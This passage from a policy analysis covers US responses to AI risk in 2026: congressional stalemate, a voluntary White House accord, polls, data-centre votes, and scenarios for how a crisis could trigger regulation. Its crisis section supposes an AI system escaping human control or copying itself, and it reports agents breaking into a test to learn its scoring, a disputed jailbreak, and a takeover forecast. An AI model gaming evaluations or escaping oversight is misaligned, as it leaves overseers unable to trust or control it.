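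Congress talked more about AI after these warnings but did not pass a law. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators still disagreed about how far a safety bill should go. Four days later, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

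### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply much of the industry's computing power, did not sign. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

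The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

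A company could meet every deadline in the Accord without slowing down. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The Accord may do more to prepare for a slowdown than to restrain companies, because auditors would give the government people inside the companies who understood the work. Almost every proposal for a slowdown needs such people.

The government has also left some of its plans unpublished. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

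### Cyberattacks and outages in the autumn

In October researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

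Later that month hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They hijacked one of the company's AI tools, but they also used sham job interviews and months of ordinary preparation. The FBI blamed North Korea.

Neither event gave people much reason to blame frontier developers. In the PHP case, AI had helped defenders find the flaws, and the worst did not happen. In the Binance case, people could blame a hostile state. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Officials who believe that will tell companies to improve their security before they tell AI companies to slow down.

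The November outages show what can happen when nobody knows the cause of a failure. On Friday 13 November air traffic centres began receiving unstable radar and communications data, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights (EconoTimes, *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack*, 2026). Microsoft's office software had failed earlier that week, and customers of several large banks reported outages the following Monday (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, 2026).

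The FAA expanded an AI tool for planning air traffic three days before grounding every US flight, so many people suspected the tool. Officials said it had no connection to the network that failed, and blamed old equipment and a contractor's router. The root cause remained unproven, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026).

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that AI might be responsible for the outages. His source was "one guy in the tech industry" whom he would not name (Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called the situation a "head-scratcher" (Carter (2026), in *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation ‘head-scratcher’*). The White House attributed the outages to separate failures during software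 updates and equipment upgrades. Trump said he wasn't worried, and lawmakers asked him to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to investigate major incidents. If a worse outage occurs, the United States may again have no trusted body to determine the cause.

### What the polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

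People can say AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular law. In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* had people choose between strict regulation because of the risks, which got 59%, and minimal regulation to promote innovation, which got 25%. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that in October more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In one poll cited by Public Citizen, a consumer group, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, but 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. None of these questions required people to accept a slower economy or a smaller lead over China in exchange for restricting AI.

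The argument about competing with China may be weaker with voters than politicians assume. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

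Politicians have more reason to ignore these views if few people base their votes on them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A group founded by Alex Bores, a prominent supporter of AI regulation, commissioned the poll, so the low ranking can't be attributed to bias from opponents of regulation. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,554 adults in July what they wanted candidates to discuss, the economy came far ahead of other subjects.

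Neither party would obviously gain by making AI an issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans. Another 39% trusted neither party. A party that acted decisively might win over some of that last group, but it would also take the blame if a slowdown hurt the economy.

### The votes on data centres

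In the 3 November elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The industry lost heavily on either count, and Bernie Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress.

The votes are much weaker evidence of what people think about frontier AI. In a March survey of 1,397 adults, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. When giving reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard. Someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons may be happy for a company to train the same model in another state. The measures also appeared mainly in places where opponents were already organised,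 so the votes do not represent the whole country.

Local bans could still slow construction if enough places adopted them. They would not affect the chips already running, and a developer that needs only a few very large sites can look for a town willing to host them. A federal moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders also supports, would be much harder to avoid.

### Congress after the elections

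Once Democrats take control of both houses in January, they will choose which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican votes to pass them, and Trump could then veto them.

Congressional committees are also fighting over which of them should lead on AI. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that these disputes were slowing a bipartisan effort to regulate AI. AI affects commerce, security, energy and employment, so several committees can claim jurisdiction, and each can hold up a bill. In September Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special Senate committee on AI with the power to demand executives' communications and financial records. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the candidates for majority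 leader, asking them to put AI safety on their first-day agenda.

Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a single AI committee for both houses, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek. This would end many of the disputes. But the atomic energy committee belonged to the small group that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power for two decades, and an AI committee could become as close to its industry. The Republican Thomas Massie doubts that Congress will "bite the hand that feeds it".

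Two Democrats and a Republican in the House are forming an AI safety caucus. A caucus can help members of both parties agree on a bill before a crisis, though it cannot pass or block one itself.

#### Sanders's call for a pause

On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards are in place (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

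Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill next year. He will probably chair the committee on health and labour, which would let him hold hearings on AI and jobs but give him no control over the Commerce Committee. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has supported similar ideas. The bill is very unlikely to become law under Trump without a crisis. But Congress has tended to turn to existing proposals after disasters, and the bill gives it one for a halt.

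### Four kinds of crisis

The kind of crisis would affect the response at least as much as its size. In this table, a measure is "ready" if officials already have the power to use it or someone has drafted it.

| Crisis | Who would probably get the blame | Time to prove the cause | Measures closest to ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack aided by AI | The attacker, then whoever released the model | Days to years | Limits on open weights; checks on DNA orders |
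| Long infrastructure failure | The operator, its suppliers or a foreign state | Months | Security rules for operators |
| AI system acting outside human control | The developer | Weeks, if the developer shares its records | Emergency orders to stop work |
| Sudden job loss | Employers, AI companies and the government | Years | Help for workers; limits on data centres |

#### An attack aided by AI

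Police might learn quickly that an attacker had used AI. On New Year's Day 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan it. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him only information already on the internet. The case led to no new limits on AI. After a much deadlier attack, AI companies would probably make the same defence, and the argument would be about whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

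Finding the attacker can take much longer. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI did not publicly name its main suspect until 2008. If an attacker had used a hosted model, the model's maker might have a record of the conversation, but if the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, there might be no record unless police found the machine.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI had that ability but models had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened, the estimate was 0.4%. If those chances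 stayed constant for ten years, the total risk with such AI would be about 14% without these measures and 4% with them.

These forecasts strengthen the case for narrow measures after a biological attack, since the experts expected screening and safeguards to remove most of the added risk. A government that believed the forecasts might see little need to stop frontier training. But developers of open-weight models would face the strongest calls for a ban, because users can remove those models' safeguards.

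#### A long infrastructure failure

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators took three months to publish the main causes, which included overgrown trees in Ohio and a software bug that silenced control-room alarms. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards compulsory for electricity companies, but it did not regulate software developers.

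A failure involving AI would probably follow the same pattern. If an attacker used a model to shut down a power grid, the public could blame the attacker, the company that ran the grid, the supplier of the faulty software or the maker of the model. The roles of the first three are easier to understand, and governments already have powers over grid operators. About three weeks after a ransomware attack closed the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, federal officials ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. That was very fast, but the order applied to the industry that had been attacked.

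#### A system outside human control

A system that acted outside human control would provide the strongest case against frontier development itself, because there might be no human attacker to blame. If it ran on its developer's servers, investigators could read its records. METR published its account of the July break-in by the end of August. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so the episode looked more like a badly run experiment than an attempt to take power.

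A worse incident might be just as open to interpretation. The developer could blame one test environment, and its rivals could say their own models were safe. A halt across the industry would need evidence that other companies' systems shared the problem. Investigators would also need the developer to give them its records. If the system had copied itself elsewhere, or someone had stolen its weights, finding out what had happened could take much longer.

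The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders to stop work would suit this crisis best, but they exist only in a discussion draft. Until Congress passes something similar, officials would have to ask the developer to stop, or interpret another law broadly enough to require it to.

#### Sudden job loss

Job loss could affect more voters than any of the other crises, but its cause would be the hardest to prove. Companies also cut jobs because of high interest rates, weak sales or earlier overhiring, and some might blame AI to make ordinary cuts look modern. Proof could also take years. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but economists didn't publish the best-known estimate of its exports' effect on American factory jobs until 2013, when most of the losses had already happened.

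Voters may demand action on job losses before economists agree that AI is causing them. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and most people can tell when their own employer replaces colleagues with software. But the obvious remedies are help for people out of work, taxes on AI companies and payments to the public, rather than limits on AI development. Last summer Sanders proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. Such a plan would give the government and voters a reason to want the companies to grow.

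### How governments might react

Few forecasters have quantified how governments would respond to an AI crisis. The events of 2026 and older cases suggest four broad reactions, and a government could combine them.

#### A halt

A government that believed the next model might be catastrophic would have good reason to order a halt, since better security rules or an audit six months later would not help.

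The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what a halt to AI development may require. After one crashed in October 2018, regulators let the rest keep flying. When a second crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model within a day and most other countries followed. The United States gave in on the third day and kept it grounded for 20 months. The second crash mattered because its similarity to the first pointed to a design fault. The grounding was also easier because airlines had other aircraft to fly. Governments might likewise halt AI development only after a second, similar crisis, and a halt by China could put pressure on Washington.

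Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A a 5–20% chance, but Plan A is a long and elaborate agreement, so a short national halt after a crisis could be more likely. According to Newsweek, Amodei would accept a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thinks such a pause is unlikely.

China's leaders might react to different events. In September the foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" about AI. But White reports that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks. An incident that embarrassed the party or helped its opponents might frighten them more than a break-in at an American company.

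#### Tighter security and state control

Governments could instead take more control of frontier AI. Officials might decide who could use the strongest models, vet employees, guard the model weights and classify some research. In a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build human-level AI.

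The US government has moved partly in that direction. The NSA tests models for the government, the White House has approved lists of customers, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force behind the Accord's deadlines. Most of this happened without a new law, so similar measures are a likely first reaction to another crisis. They would also leave officials with access to the technology, whereas a halt would deprive them of its next version.

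State control would make theft harder and give inspectors access. It might also speed up development if the government gave its chosen companies more money, electricity and chips. It would put a few officials in charge of the most capable systems, with less scrutiny from the press and the courts.

#### Narrow bans

A ban on one product or practice is easier to pass than a limit on the whole industry because fewer people lose from it. If a biological attack led to a ban on open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little and might even gain customers. The US government decided against such a ban in 2026, but it could reconsider if investigators found a downloaded model on an attacker's computer.

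The ban would not affect existing copies, foreign models or the strongest closed systems. Politicians could say they had acted, and pressure for a wider law might then fade.

#### Faster development for defence

A cyberattack could persuade a government to speed up AI development. As long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones, defenders have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. If frontier companies stopped development and open developers continued, that head start would shrink to nothing.

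The administration has already reacted this way to Mythos. The June order directed agencies to prioritise AI-enabled cyber defence, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a separate directive set deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only months earlier, but after Mythos appeared, the White House began working on a way for agencies to use Anthropic's new models.

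But the argument is a better reason for defenders to use existing models widely than for companies to build stronger ones. A government could pause training while companies used existing models to repair software. The case for acceleration is stronger if a rival state is about to train a much more capable model, and weaker if the danger comes from losing control of one's own systems.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

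Expecting a disaster to produce regulation assumes that people will still be able to act afterwards. Forbes Australia reported that in November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, the first unmistakable crisis might leave people unable to respond. A model that had spread to private computers would be almost as hard to deal with as a takeover, however angry the public became.

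Even a law that Congress passed quickly could also take effect too late. Suppose a disaster happened on 1 July 2027 and Congress passed the SAFE AI Act 87 days later, as quickly as the 1962 drug law followed the news about thalidomide. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect until late March 2029. By then, a company that needs three months to train a frontier model could have trained several.

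Legislators acting in haste after a crisis might give officials sweeping powers with no expiry date, ban whatever tool the attacker used, or pass a bill that a company's lobbyists had ready. They could reduce these risks by debating emergency powers beforehand, including rules for evidence, court review and expiry. But that debate would need Congress's attention, and people who wait to act are counting on a crisis to get it.

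Others think warnings may be enough to make governments act. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Mythos led to an executive order before anyone had used it in a known disaster, and two models went offline in June because of a disputed jailbreak. Both warnings concerned hacking, which government agencies already dealt with, and officials could test the models themselves. Coxon and Amodei were warning about what future systems might do, which nobody could test in the same way.

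Companies also have commercial reasons to advertise how powerful their models are, as one expert told Axios, so officials may discount warnings they cannot check. Researchers who want governments to act early would probably do better to show officials a model's dangerous ability than to publish another forecast. Even so, the warnings of 2026 led only to voluntary rules and to restrictions that lasted a few weeks.
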